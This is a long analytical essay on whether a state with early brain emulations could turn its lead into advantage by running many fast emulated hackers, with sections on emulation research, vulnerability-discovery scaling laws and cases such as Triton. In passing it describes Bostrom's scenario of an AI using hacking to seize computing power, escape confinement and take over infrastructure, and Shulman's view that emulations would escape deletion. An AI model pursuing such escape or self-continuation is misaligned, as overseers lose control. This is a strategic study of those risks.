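# Emulated hackers: how a lead in brain emulation could be turned into advantage through cyber operations

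## Emulated people, hacking, and the claim that joins them

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a human mind as software. Engineers would map a particular person's brain, model how its parts interact, and run the model on a computer accurately enough that it could do what the person could do. The running program is called an emulation or, in older writing, an upload. Nobody has emulated a human, and most of the research still concerns worms, fish and insects. The prospect interests people who study international security because an emulation's owner could copy it like any other file and, given enough hardware, run it faster than a biological brain.

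According to one argument, a state with working emulations whose rivals had none would gain advantage most quickly by using many fast emulated hackers to break into its rivals' computers, because hacking needs little physical testing. The state's lead is the calendar time during which it alone has emulations.

### What counts as an emulation

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces its target's outputs by any means that works, while an emulation reproduces them by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary, which would imitate the diarist's style well but, if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, would probably invent an answer. An emulation would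 retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for hacking because an expert hacker's skill lies in handling unfamiliar systems, where imitating past output is least reliable.

An emulation in this strict sense requires recordings of a brain's activity, a map of its wiring (a connectome), and a model that uses both, along with some kind of body or substitute for one. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the nematode worm and the fruit fly. For humans, Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest volume mapped at the level of single synapses (the junctions between neurons) is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and that researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of a whole human brain at that resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Recording lags further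 behind, and no team has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at the level of single cells.

### The fruit fly of March 2026

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, beside an animated image of its brain. Its chief executive then posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest system. Events in a virtual world switched on particular sensory neurons in an existing model of the fly's brain, which had about 140,000 simplified neurons. Every 15 milliseconds the system read a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body and turned their activity into instructions such as "forward" or "turn", using translations the engineers had chosen partly by hand. Separate software, already trained to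 imitate a walking fly, moved the legs. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing, and the activity shown in the visual system had little effect on what the fly did.

Critics focused on the trained body. According to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have replaced the brain model and produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on emulation, similarly objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body already trained to walk can make even random signals look like behaviour. It holds that a proper test compares activity in the model with activity in a living fly, and asks whether the model has the memories of an individual animal.

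In an October 2026 preprint, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues built a network of 172,433 neurons from the wiring of one fly's brain and nerve cord and placed it, without training, in a simulated body. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour and reached 95% of them. They reached 18% when the researchers shuffled the network's connections, keeping the number and sign of each neuron's links, and 2% when the researchers replayed the leg commands with the senses switched off. The flies' success therefore depended on the measured wiring, which the March video could not show because it had no such control.

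The same experiments also show how much a wiring map omits. Outside the body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, and seven met the criteria set in advance. Some failures came from electrical junctions and background activity that the map does not record. A smell activated 68% of the cells in one region, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, until the researchers reduced one class of connection to 15% of its original strength.

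Emulating a hacker would be harder than emulating a fly, and not only because a human brain is larger. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a review of the popular demonstrations that followed a newer fly connectome, Mineault (2026) notes that fly brains are wired much alike from one animal to the next, whereas much of the mammalian cortex's function comes from learning. He adds that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength. A hacker's skill is learned, and presumably much of it lies in those strengths. The emulation would have to preserve a particular person's training, because a generic human brain would be useless for this purpose. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, Eon Systems intends to go on to a mouse, whose brain has more than 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and eventually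 to human scale. The argument about hacking applies only if a human emulation exists, and the work so far gives no date for one.

### Copies, speed and the budget that ties them

The argument relies on two properties of software. The economist Hanson (1994) was the first to examine their consequences at length, in *If Uploads Come First*. He noted that copies of an upload need no upbringing or professional training, so they can start work at once. Today, a state that wants a thousand more expert hackers has to find them and train them over years. With emulations, it would need one willing expert, a good scan and enough computers.

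Copying also allows ways of working that no human team has. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, describes saving a person's state at their intellectual best and restarting from it repeatedly. Each copy could spend an hour on a different approach to the same problem. One group of copies could start out convinced that an assumption is true and another that it is false, so that neither has to hold both possibilities in mind. Kaufman credits most of the post's ideas to a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman.

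Speed-up is the number of hours of thought that an emulation has in one hour of calendar time. Estimates of what might be possible are guesses: Hanson worked an example at about 260 times human speed, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), one at 10,000 times. Copies and speed draw on the same hardware, so an owner has to divide it between them:

copies × speed-up = available computing power ÷ computing power one emulation needs at human speed

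Suppose a state has hardware for 10,000 emulations at human speed. The right-hand side is then 10,000, and the state could instead run 100 emulations at 100 times human speed. In 30 calendar days, each of the 100 would live through 3,000 days, or about 8 years. Total thinking time is about 820 person-years either way, but each of the faster emulations can follow a problem for longer. The 10,000 slower emulations would suit a search that divides into separate pieces, such as combing through many unrelated programs, while the 100 faster ones would suit work in which every step depends on the one before.

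The equation gives an upper bound on what the hardware can deliver. An emulation faithful enough to have human needs would spend part of its eight years asleep, although restarting it from a rested state would recover some of that time. Hardware also can't be switched freely between running more copies and running each copy faster. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the links between chips, rather than processing power, are the main obstacles to simulating mammalian brains. They estimate that a mouse brain needs about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (a hundred trillion arithmetic operations a second), which one current high-end chip can deliver, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would take four to seven such chips. Every additional copy needs its own memory. If human brains needed memory and processing power in the same ratio, a state short of memory would have processing power to spare and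 would tend to run a few fast emulations, until communication between the chips limited their speed.

The equation also includes only thinking. Hanson remarked that the outside world seems sluggish to a fast upload, and other computers seem slow. For an emulated hacker running at 100 times human speed, a ten-minute wait for a program to finish feels like nearly 17 hours.

### Five terms from computer security

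A door lock can illustrate the vocabulary. Suppose thousands of offices use a lock whose bolt slips back if someone lifts the handle in a certain way. The defect is a **vulnerability**, a flaw that lets someone do what the system was meant to prevent. A reliable technique or tool for lifting the handle that way is an **exploit**. Until the manufacturer learns of the defect, it is a **zero-day**, because the manufacturer has had zero days to fix it. Once the manufacturer finds out, it may send customers a redesigned bolt. The software equivalent is a **patch**, a change to the product that removes the vulnerability. Like the new bolt, a patch works only where someone has installed it.

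Using an exploit is like opening a door, which is a small part of a burglary. The burglar also has to choose the building, learn which locks it has, get past the guard, find the right office, remove the papers and perhaps arrange to come back. An **intrusion** is the whole operation, from studying the target to acting inside it. An important difference from burglary is that a burglar must visit each door, whereas a working exploit can be copied with almost no effort, and every machine running the same unpatched program may have the same flaw.

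### The claim in steps

The argument for emulated hackers has eight steps. Each assumes that the leading state has working emulations of capable people and the hardware to run many of them.

1. Hacking is mostly thought and computing. Emulated hackers can build and test an attack on computers their owner already has, so the work speeds up with them, while a new missile still has to wait for its test flights.
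2. More hackers, and faster ones, find more vulnerabilities and write more exploits, at a rate that keeps reasonable pace with their total thinking time.
3. The other stages of an intrusion shorten too, so that an exploit becomes access to a rival's working systems before the lead runs out.
4. Some of that access reaches the rival's own research programmes, including its work on emulation. The intruders can watch, steal or sabotage, and the lead lengthens.
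5. Other intrusions yield computing power, which enlarges the budget and pays for more hackers.
6. The rival cannot find and patch its vulnerabilities as fast as the emulated hackers find and use them.
7. The rival's automated defences do not make up for its lack of emulated defenders.
8. Broad access to the rival's systems adds up to a lasting strategic gain. At the extreme it gives a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others.

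Some steps matter more than others. Without sabotage and stolen computing power there is no feedback, and the leading state gets only a period of unusually good espionage that ends when its rivals catch up. That period may be brief if patching keeps pace. But the leading state does not need every step to hold in full, since even a modest extension of its lead could be valuable for reasons unrelated to hacking.

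No emulated hackers exist, so none of this can be measured directly. The closest measured case is AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision. Their owners can copy them and run many at once. But they are not emulations of people, and their strengths and weaknesses differ from those of human experts, so results about them apply to the steps only by analogy.

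### Where the parts come from

No single author appears to make the whole argument. Hanson covers the copying and speed of emulated people, but he wrote that there seemed to be "no clear military implications" beyond the speed of the transition and the general risks of change. In his view, uploaded soldiers would be one more case of cheaper labour, which is little guide to whether attack costs more than defence. He did accept that a sudden transition could bring military instability.

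Hanson's reasoning fits a world where every country has uploads. The argument about hackers concerns the period before that, when one state has the cheap labour and its rivals still pay human wages. Skilled labour is also a large part of the cost of hacking, so a fall in its price might itself alter the balance between attack and defence. Hanson expected illicit copying of uploads to be a serious problem, with the theft of a single copy leading to perhaps millions of enslaved ones. The leading state would be exposed to this danger, because its emulated hackers would be among the most valuable files for a rival to steal.

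Bostrom's *Superintelligence* introduces hacking as a strategic skill. It lists six tasks at which an artificial agent might so far surpass everyone else that the skill amounts to a "superpower": improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic production. Hacking is included because it could let such an agent seize computing power over the internet, escape from confinement, steal money, and take control of infrastructure and military robots. Several of the eight steps resemble these uses.

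But the agent Bostrom has in mind there is a machine that is far better at hacking than all of humanity and acts on its own behalf. The emulated hackers would be human experts working for a government, and their advantage would come from their number and speed. Bostrom does discuss minds of that sort elsewhere in the book, such as an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed that could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Whether a great many hours of human-level thought would amount to the kind of superiority he describes depends largely on how much extra effort increases the number of vulnerabilities found.

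The link between emulation and computer security comes from *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014), which tied the technology's danger to the balance between attackers and defenders. Recent policy writing has not taken the point much further. *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026), a commentary from the Indian think tank ORF, warns that digitised minds in military or government systems could speed up decisions and raise the risk of escalation, and it recommends security standards for neural data. It does not consider emulations as attackers, and it accepts the March demonstration as a breakthrough in uploading a fly.

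## Why hacking needs little physical testing, and where it still does

The argument for emulated hackers starts from the idea that hacking is mostly thinking and computing, so it speeds up when the hacker does. Someone looking for a vulnerability reads part of a program and forms a guess about how it might fail, for instance that it never checks the length of a name the user types in. She runs the program on her own computer with a very long name, sees whether it crashes, and revises her guess. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, describe the work as "repeated cycles of hypothesis formulation and testing".

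Reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without seeing its source code, follow much the same loop. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, asked 16 of them to recreate a recent job on screen. They began with an overview of the program, picked out the parts most likely to matter and ran experiments on those parts. They repeated the last two steps until they had what they wanted. The jobs had originally taken from several hours to weeks. Experience helped them decide where to look and recognise familiar patterns.

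Hackers can write and test an attack entirely inside a computer, because a test on a copy of a program is a test of the program itself. Missiles and aircraft need test flights, which use up materials, crews and time on a test range, and designers who think faster do not speed these up.

A computer can also check many of the results. If the guess concerns a memory error, a crash can confirm it, and checking tools can tell real errors from imagined ones almost perfectly. Other flaws, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, don't cause a crash, so someone has to judge whether the program did what its makers intended. An emulation would make that judgement at its own speed, because it only requires thinking.

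AI agents already run this loop without leaving the computer. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave a model from the AI company Anthropic a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection. The model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to test them. The researchers ran many copies at once and assigned each a different file, so that the copies would not all find the same flaw. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

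Testing also works without source code. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models versions of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from before and after 21 recent patches. The models could run their attempts on a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, which crashed when they triggered the flaw. The strongest model triggered 18 of the 21 flaws, all within six hours, and turned eight of them into exploits that gave full control of the machine. This was easier than finding new flaws, because a patch shows where to look, but none of the work needed a physical test.

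### What a fast mind waits for

An emulated hacker would still have to wait for other programs. The time that a task takes is

calendar time = thinking time ÷ speed-up + machine time

Thinking time covers everything the hacker does at the speed of their own mind, including reading and typing. Machine time is time spent waiting for a computer to build the program from its source code, run a test or restart after a crash. Running the emulation faster shortens only thinking time.

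Suppose a task takes a human expert 160 hours, of which 144 are thinking and 16 are waiting for tests. An emulation running at 100 times human speed would do the thinking in 1.44 hours but still wait 16 hours, so it would finish in about 17.4 hours, about 9 times faster than the human. If its owner spread the tests over many machines and cut the waiting to 1.6 hours, the emulation would finish in about 3 hours, about 53 times faster. A human expert with the same extra machines would also save some time, and the emulation would be about 48 times faster than that expert.

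| Speed-up | Gain with 16 hours of machine time | Gain with 1.6 hours of machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 92 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they bear on how an owner would divide hardware between running more copies and running them faster. With 16 hours of machine time, going from 10 to 100 times human speed takes ten times the computing power per emulation and less than doubles the gain. Ten times as many copies at the lower speed would usually get more done, if the work can be divided among them. The owner could also pause an emulation while its tests run and use its processors to run another copy, which would save hardware but not finish the task any sooner.

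Hanson, who remarked that computers would seem slower to a fast upload, also predicted that such uploads would find computers less valuable and use them less, though still a great deal. For a hacker, this would mean thinking longer before each test. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated bug-finding systems that the US defence research agency DARPA ran until 2025, the target programs took between 16 and 492 seconds to build, according to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. At 100 times human speed, an emulation could think for almost 14 hours during the longest of those builds, and might find the answer by reading the code instead of running the test. Because extra thought can replace some machine time, the formula, which treats the two as fixed, somewhat understates what a fast mind could do.

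Measurements of AI agents give a rough idea of how large machine time is, although they differ and come mostly from programming and other general tasks rather than hacking. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that the model's own computation took 71 to 98% of the running time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports only 40 to 45% for a set of programming tasks, partly because it counts the time each agent's working environment takes to start. By the formula, faster thinking can speed up a worker that waits 2% of the time by at most a factor of 50, and one that waits 60% of the time by at most a factor of 1.7. The ceiling would be higher for an emulation of a human expert, because people read and write more slowly than these agents and so would spend a smaller share of their day waiting.

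Even when the model speeds up only modestly, the other software in a task limits the overall gain. In one workload in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025), moving the model to a better processor cut the model's share of the running time from 88% to 77%. If the other software took equally long on both systems, the model ran about 2.2 times as fast, but the whole task ran only about 1.9 times as fast.

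More machines shorten the waiting only when the work can be split among them. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 430,000 calls that 43 developers' coding agents made to other programs. Only 4% of the calls lasted longer than a minute, but they took 85% of the total time, so an owner would concentrate on the few long jobs. Some of these are easy to split. Fuzzing, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, and all seven finalists in the DARPA contest ran many fuzzers side by side. But the search for the cause of one crash is hard to split, because each run depends on the result of the last one.

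### Where the work leaves the computer

All of this assumes that the hacker has a copy of the target. Commercial software is easy to get. Microsoft posts its corrected Windows files in a public catalogue, and Xiao and colleagues needed about two hours of computer time to turn them into something like readable code and compare the versions. For a product sold to businesses, a trial licence may be enough. In 2020 the British security company Sophos searched its trial-licence records and found several of its firewalls registered under one name, with activity that looked like exploit development. Sophos' *Pacific Rim timeline* attributes the research, with medium confidence, to an institute of Sichuan Silence, a company in Chengdu.

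Getting the copy that way exposed the researchers. Sophos' *Hunter Versus Spy* (2024) describes how the company installed monitoring software on the attackers' research devices and obtained custom exploits before the attackers could use them widely. Emulated hackers would need test copies with no connection to the maker. Software written for a single organisation is even harder to get, because it is not on sale and somebody must steal it first. If a service runs only on its owner's servers, there is no copy to get, so every test has to run on the live system, at that system's speed and where its owner may notice.

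Routers, cameras and similar devices run firmware, which is software written for particular hardware. Makers often offer it for download, and researchers can otherwise extract it from a device bought in a shop. Firmware is difficult to run without the device because it depends on components that are missing. *FirmCure* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to diagnose and repair these failures, and got network services working in 19 of 21 firmware images from ten makers. The system reproduced ten known vulnerabilities and found five new ones. However, it replaces the device's own kernel with a generic one, so it cannot be used to study flaws in the original kernel or in dedicated hardware. *FirmPilot* (2026), a similar system, has to reconstruct a device's surroundings from incomplete information, and some of the earlier systems described in the paper attach real hardware for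 the more complex components. An attacker who needs the device can usually buy it, so the delay is the time needed for delivery and some soldering.

Industrial equipment is harder to obtain, and it is only part of the target. The best documented case is Triton, malware that attackers placed in the safety controllers of the Petro Rabigh petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. These Triconex controllers shut a plant down when conditions become dangerous. According to Security Affairs' *Russian Government-owned research institute linked to Triton attacks*, the security company FireEye concluded that the attackers had built and tested their tool beforehand, which required hardware and software that are not widely available. It is unclear how the attackers got them. SecurityWeek suggests that they may have bought the equipment or borrowed it from a government-owned utility, and may have stolen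 the software.

A private company was able to build a replica of the controller. Carcano (2018), in *TRITON*, reports that his team at the security firm Nozomi Networks bought the components and got them working together, wiring two panels directly to each other because it could not find the right cables. In Dark Reading's *Researchers Release Free TRITON/TRISIS Malware Detection Tools*, he says that writing such malware would be less difficult and expensive than one might think, and that the controller's engineering software sells for about $3. The team published its results about eight months after the malware became public. However, it had the finished malware to learn from, and it rebuilt only the controller, not the plant it was connected to.

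Learning about the plant takes longer. The security researcher who writes as samvartaka (2018) judged that the attack would not scale well even to other sites with Triconex controllers, because attackers have to understand each industrial process. Mandiant, a security firm now part of Google Cloud, says that a sophisticated industrial attack takes time "often measured in years", which the attackers spend learning the process and building tools. The makers of Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reportedly rehearsed on real centrifuges. Even careful preparation can miss problems. E&E News recounts that a safety controller at Petro Rabigh shut down part of the plant in June 2017, that the specialists who examined it found nothing very unusual, and that a second shutdown in August exposed the malware. If the attackers caused both shutdowns, as seems likely, their tool failed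 twice on the real plant after whatever testing they had done elsewhere.

Some flaws are in the hardware itself, such as tiny timing differences that leak a processor's secrets. Software models of a chip generally leave out such details, so a researcher needs access to the real processor, though that access can be remote. In *ProcReverser* (2026), AI agents design an experiment, write the test program and send it to a machine that contains the target chip, which returns the measurements. The agents can propose up to ten plans per question and repair a failing program up to ten times per plan, so a single question can take dozens of runs. An attacker has to buy the chip only once and can then run the same loop of writing and testing programs, limited by the chip's speed. More chips allow more tests in parallel.

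An organisation's internal network is the hardest target to copy, because the attacker has to know which machines and software versions it contains and how they connect. That information exists only inside the organisation, and it changes. The Triton files contained the network address of the controller they were meant for, which Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* takes as a sign that the attackers had gathered detailed information beforehand. The controller also accepted new programs only while a physical key on it was turned to the programming position. The attackers would have learned from a replica that the key mattered, but not which position the staff at Petro Rabigh left it in.

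### How much of the work fits inside the fast loop

Nobody seems to have measured what share of offensive work needs only a copy of the target, but these cases suggest a rough division. Research on operating systems, browsers, phones and business software falls almost entirely within the fast loop. So does much of the research on Linux-based devices, which Hong and colleagues put at 58% of the "internet of things". These products make up a large part of what any ministry or laboratory runs. According to Xiao and colleagues, scarce expertise has held back writing exploits for them more than any other step. Fast emulated experts would therefore help most where a copy of the target is easiest to get.

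Learning a particular network or industrial plant falls largely outside the loop, and the formula counts it almost entirely as waiting. An emulated hacker could still speed up some of the work in such operations. According to Google Cloud, the Triton attackers stole passwords with two tools, one publicly available and one custom-made. Both can be built and tested on any office computer. An emulated team could prepare such tools in an afternoon and then spend months finding out where to use them.

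A state that expects to have emulations first could buy firewalls, safety controllers and processors, and store old versions of software, before its first emulated hacker starts work, so that waiting for them doesn't use up its lead. Maps of a rival's networks are harder to stockpile because they go out of date, and the emulated hackers would have to keep updating them from inside systems that run at ordinary speed.

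## How vulnerability research scales with more and faster hackers

Much vulnerability research on common software needs only a copy of the target, so a state with emulated hackers could put far more hours into it than any state can today. The second step of the argument assumes that the number of vulnerabilities found would grow roughly in proportion to those hours. That depends on how hard the remaining flaws are to find. If all the flaws in a program were equally hard to find, 100 times the effort would yield about 100 times as many, at least until they began to run out. If each flaw were much harder to find than the last, the same effort might yield only a few more. Studies of software testing, fuzzing and paid bug hunts have reached widely different answers.

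### Why later flaws cost more

The oldest evidence comes from ordinary software testing. In the 1980s an engineer named Adams studied the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found that reliability improved very slowly. After t tests, with each flaw fixed as it came up, the chance that the next test would fail was about k/t, where k is a constant. Software that runs for 10,000 hours between failures therefore needs at least about 10,000 hours of testing.

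Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, explain the pattern. Each flaw has its own probability E of showing up in any one test, so the chance that it is still hidden after t tests is e^(−Et). Flaws that show up often disappear early, and the ones that remain are rarer. In a large program, with many flaws of every degree of rarity, the separate curves add up to k/t. Testers find flaws at the rate at which tests fail, so adding up k/t over all the tests gives

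flaws found after t tests ≈ k × ln t

Under this logarithmic law, every tenfold increase in testing yields the same number of new flaws. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours yields as many as going from 100 to 1,000, but takes ten times the work. The formula holds while the number of tests is well above the number of flaws and well below the number of possible inputs to the program, which is a very wide range for large programs.

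The logarithmic relationship between effort and flaws found comes from how the flaws vary in difficulty, and a different spread of difficulty gives a different relationship. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), describes an extreme case in which a system has a million flaws, each of which would surface only once in a billion hours. Some flaw then surfaces about every 1,000 hours. Someone who searches for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, or 0.1% of the total, and the next one takes about as long to find as the first. In such a system, 100 times the effort would find about 100 times as many flaws.

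### What more machines buy

A state can scale up fuzzing just by buying more computers. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, they found the same flaws in half the time. With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to expose a set of known vulnerabilities fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. But each additional new flaw needed several times as many machines as the one before.

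They illustrate this with an imaginary case. Google has stopped finding flaws in its software with 25,000 machines, so it switches to 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer for a month would then need 250 million machines to find five more, and might still find fewer.

Their model resembles Brady's. If flaw i has probability p_i of turning up with any one input, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

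S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)ⁿ]

and doubling the machines doubles n. When a few flaws are common and very many are rare, S(n) grows by a roughly constant amount with each doubling. Böhme and Falk note that the law fails if all flaws are equally likely to turn up, as in Anderson's extreme case. They take the shape of their curves as evidence that real flaws are distributed unevenly.

Böhme and Falk only simulated thousands of machines, by taking recordings of smaller runs and dividing the times by the number of machines, as if every machine shared its discoveries instantly. They could count vulnerabilities directly only on a set of 25 programs with known flaws. Elsewhere they counted crashes or measured how much of a program's code the fuzzer had reached. Code reached is a reasonable substitute, because the number of bugs found tends to rise in proportion to it, according to work cited in *Large-Scale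 Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025). The same paper cites a seven-day experiment in which the code reached also grew roughly logarithmically.

Results on some programs were worse than the law predicts. On Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On another program, libxml2, progress unexpectedly sped up again after a slow stretch, so a slowdown does not necessarily mean that a search has found everything.

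The law also assumes that the tool stays the same. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, one replied that better ways of generating inputs can cut the resources needed to find a flaw "by orders of magnitude". Choosing where to search also matters. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated different strategies for allotting extra fuzzing sessions, and finding each vulnerability took between about 92 and 680 sessions, depending on the strategy. Emulated experts could improve tools and choose targets, so they might do better than a fuzzer with the same computing power.

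### What more people buy

The best data on human hackers come from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on the website HackerOne. Most discoveries came within weeks of launch. The rate then fell as about 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, much more slowly than the 1/t decline in software testing.

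Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, put people and machines into one formula:

rate of discovery = C × t^(−α)

C is roughly the rate at the start, and α measures how quickly the search gets harder. If α is 0, the total number of vulnerabilities found grows in proportion to effort. If α is 1, the formula gives the logarithmic law. Between 0 and 1, the total grows as t^(1−α), and above 1 it levels off. Lohn and Jackson put α at about 0.4 for the bounty hunters as a group and 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers. Those fuzzers don't use their earlier results to guide the search, which may be why they do worse than the ones Böhme and Falk tested.

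With α at 0.4, 100 times the effort finds about 16 times as many flaws (100^0.6). The bounty data are an imperfect guide to a state's own team. Maillart and colleagues found that researchers leave older programmes for new ones, so part of the decline reflects people losing interest, and a team that stayed on the job might see a slower one. But bounty programmes also keep attracting newcomers who look at the software in their own way, a benefit a fixed team doesn't get.

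Maillart and colleagues also looked at how the number of flaws found grows with the number of researchers. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in a given programme. In their model, the chance of another find is a fixed fraction of the chance of the last one. If that fraction were 80%, a researcher would find about five in all. But twice as many researchers found more than twice as many flaws in total. Cause and effect may be partly reversed, since programmes with more flaws or better rewards presumably attract more people. Maillart and colleagues explain the pattern by the fact that each person tests a program in their own way and so finds flaws that others miss. The idea goes back to Brady and colleagues, who had noticed that when one tester passes on a program that seems reliable, the next often finds important bugs quite quickly.

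### 100 hackers against 10,000

Suppose 100 hackers search a program for a month and find 30 flaws. The table compares them with 10,000 equally good hackers who search the same program for the same month. The logarithmic case assumes that each tenfold increase in effort adds 15 flaws.

| How finds grow with effort | Found by 100 hackers | Found by 10,000 hackers | Extra hackers per extra flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
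| In proportion | 30 | 3,000 | 3 |
| As effort^0.6, the bounty estimate | 30 | 475 | 22 |
| Logarithmically | 30 | 60 | 330 |

The same investment yields either 100 times as many flaws or twice as many, but in all three cases the larger team finds the first 30 much sooner. If only total effort matters and nobody has to wait for machines, it finds them in about seven hours. That speed matters to a state with a short lead, although the flaws found first are also the ones that others are most likely to find.

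Lohn and Jackson's comparison of speed with creativity suggests the same. They compare a searcher ten times faster than the bounty hunters with one that starts at the hunters' rate but has an α ten times smaller, so that its finds hardly slow down. The faster searcher may find more at first, but the more creative one always overtakes it. If ten times the speed means ten times as many attempts each week, their formula puts the more creative searcher ahead in weekly finds after about 46 weeks and in total finds after about three years. Emulation mainly offers speed and numbers, which would be more useful than creativity during a lead of a year or two.

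All of these laws apply to one program at a time. If the state split its 10,000 hackers into 100 teams and gave each a different program of the same kind, the teams would find about 3,000 flaws in total, even under the logarithmic law. The number of flaws found therefore grows almost in proportion to effort as long as there are fresh targets worth attacking, and much more slowly after that. Targets are plentiful because governments and laboratories run a great many products. According to Anderson, experienced testers know that most bugs are in recently added code, so every update creates new places to look. He also doubts that volunteers examine obscure parts of Linux, such as its smartcard drivers, as closely as an enemy government might. But a state targeting one particular rival cares only about the limited number of products that rival uses.

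### What copying adds

The argument so far would also apply to ordinary human hackers. An owner of emulations could also restart them from their best saved state, as Kaufman described. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The owner would delete each copy after its task, freeing the hardware for the next one. For longer work, the owner could save the emulation again after it had learned what the task requires and start each copy from there.

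Saving an emulation after it has learned a program suits vulnerability research, where much of the work is getting to know a large body of code. Suppose that an expert needs 400 hours to learn a program and then 40 hours to search one part of it. A hundred people who each learned the program and searched a different part would need 44,000 hours. One emulation could learn the program once, and 100 copies of it could each search a part, for a total of 4,400 hours. This is equivalent to having ten times as much effort, which would find ten times as many flaws under the proportional law but only 15 more under the logarithmic law in the table. The saved copy would go out of date as the program changed, and the owner would have to pay for some of the learning again.

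Shulman also describes a way to improve the hackers themselves. The owner could teach thousands of copies by different methods, test them all, and repeat the process with the best. Better hackers might lower α, which adding more hackers doesn't do.

Emulations would also help with secrecy. A stock of zero-days loses much of its value if one team member talks. If each human employee had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, a team of 100 would have about a 10% chance of a leak that year, and a team of 10,000 would almost certainly have one. Shulman suggests that the owner of an emulation could examine its loyalties exhaustively, with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software, and could delete each copy after a limited time, before its values drift. Because copies of one person start with the same loyalties, the test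 results for one copy would at first apply to all of them, but they would also share any disloyalty the tests missed.

These two uses of copying conflict. Deleting a copy prevents drift because it erases everything the copy has experienced, including what it has learned about the target. If a copy has spent months studying a rival's software and the owner saves it to keep that knowledge, the owner also saves any change of heart the copy had during those months.

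Shulman expects that emulations concerned for their own survival would rather escape than accept deletion, so the scheme also requires people who would willingly give up one copy of themselves for the sake of the group. An owner would have particular reason to make sure that hackers are willing, since they are better placed than most to break out of the computers they run on.

### What copies of one mind miss

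Adding people to a search for vulnerabilities helps partly because different people notice different flaws, whereas copies of one person would, at least at first, notice the same ones. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and any given expert would notice only 20 of them, however long they looked. Ten thousand copies of that expert would find at most 20. Ten different experts would find about 89 if what each noticed were independent of what the others noticed. Real experts' findings would overlap more than this, because they learn from each other and read the same books, but emulating a modest number of different people would still make up for much of the variety lost by using copies.

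Copies also become different as they work, and an owner could encourage this by starting them from different assumptions, as Jeff Kaufman suggested, or by training them in different specialisms. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, Hanson argues that copies adapted to different tasks may be hard to merge back into one mind with all their skills, and that the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. Relying on brief copies of a single central emulation could therefore greatly reduce innovation.

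Hanson's reply also questions the value of uniform loyalty. He points out that people with identical values can still coordinate badly, and that property rights, contracts and trade already deliver most of the gains that Shulman expects. Evolution has long shaped human minds to work in loyal teams, so he thinks making them more loyal might weaken other traits, such as mental agility. That would hurt vulnerability research, because finding unusual flaws depends on mental agility. The objection is weaker if the owner only selects loyal people and doesn't alter them.

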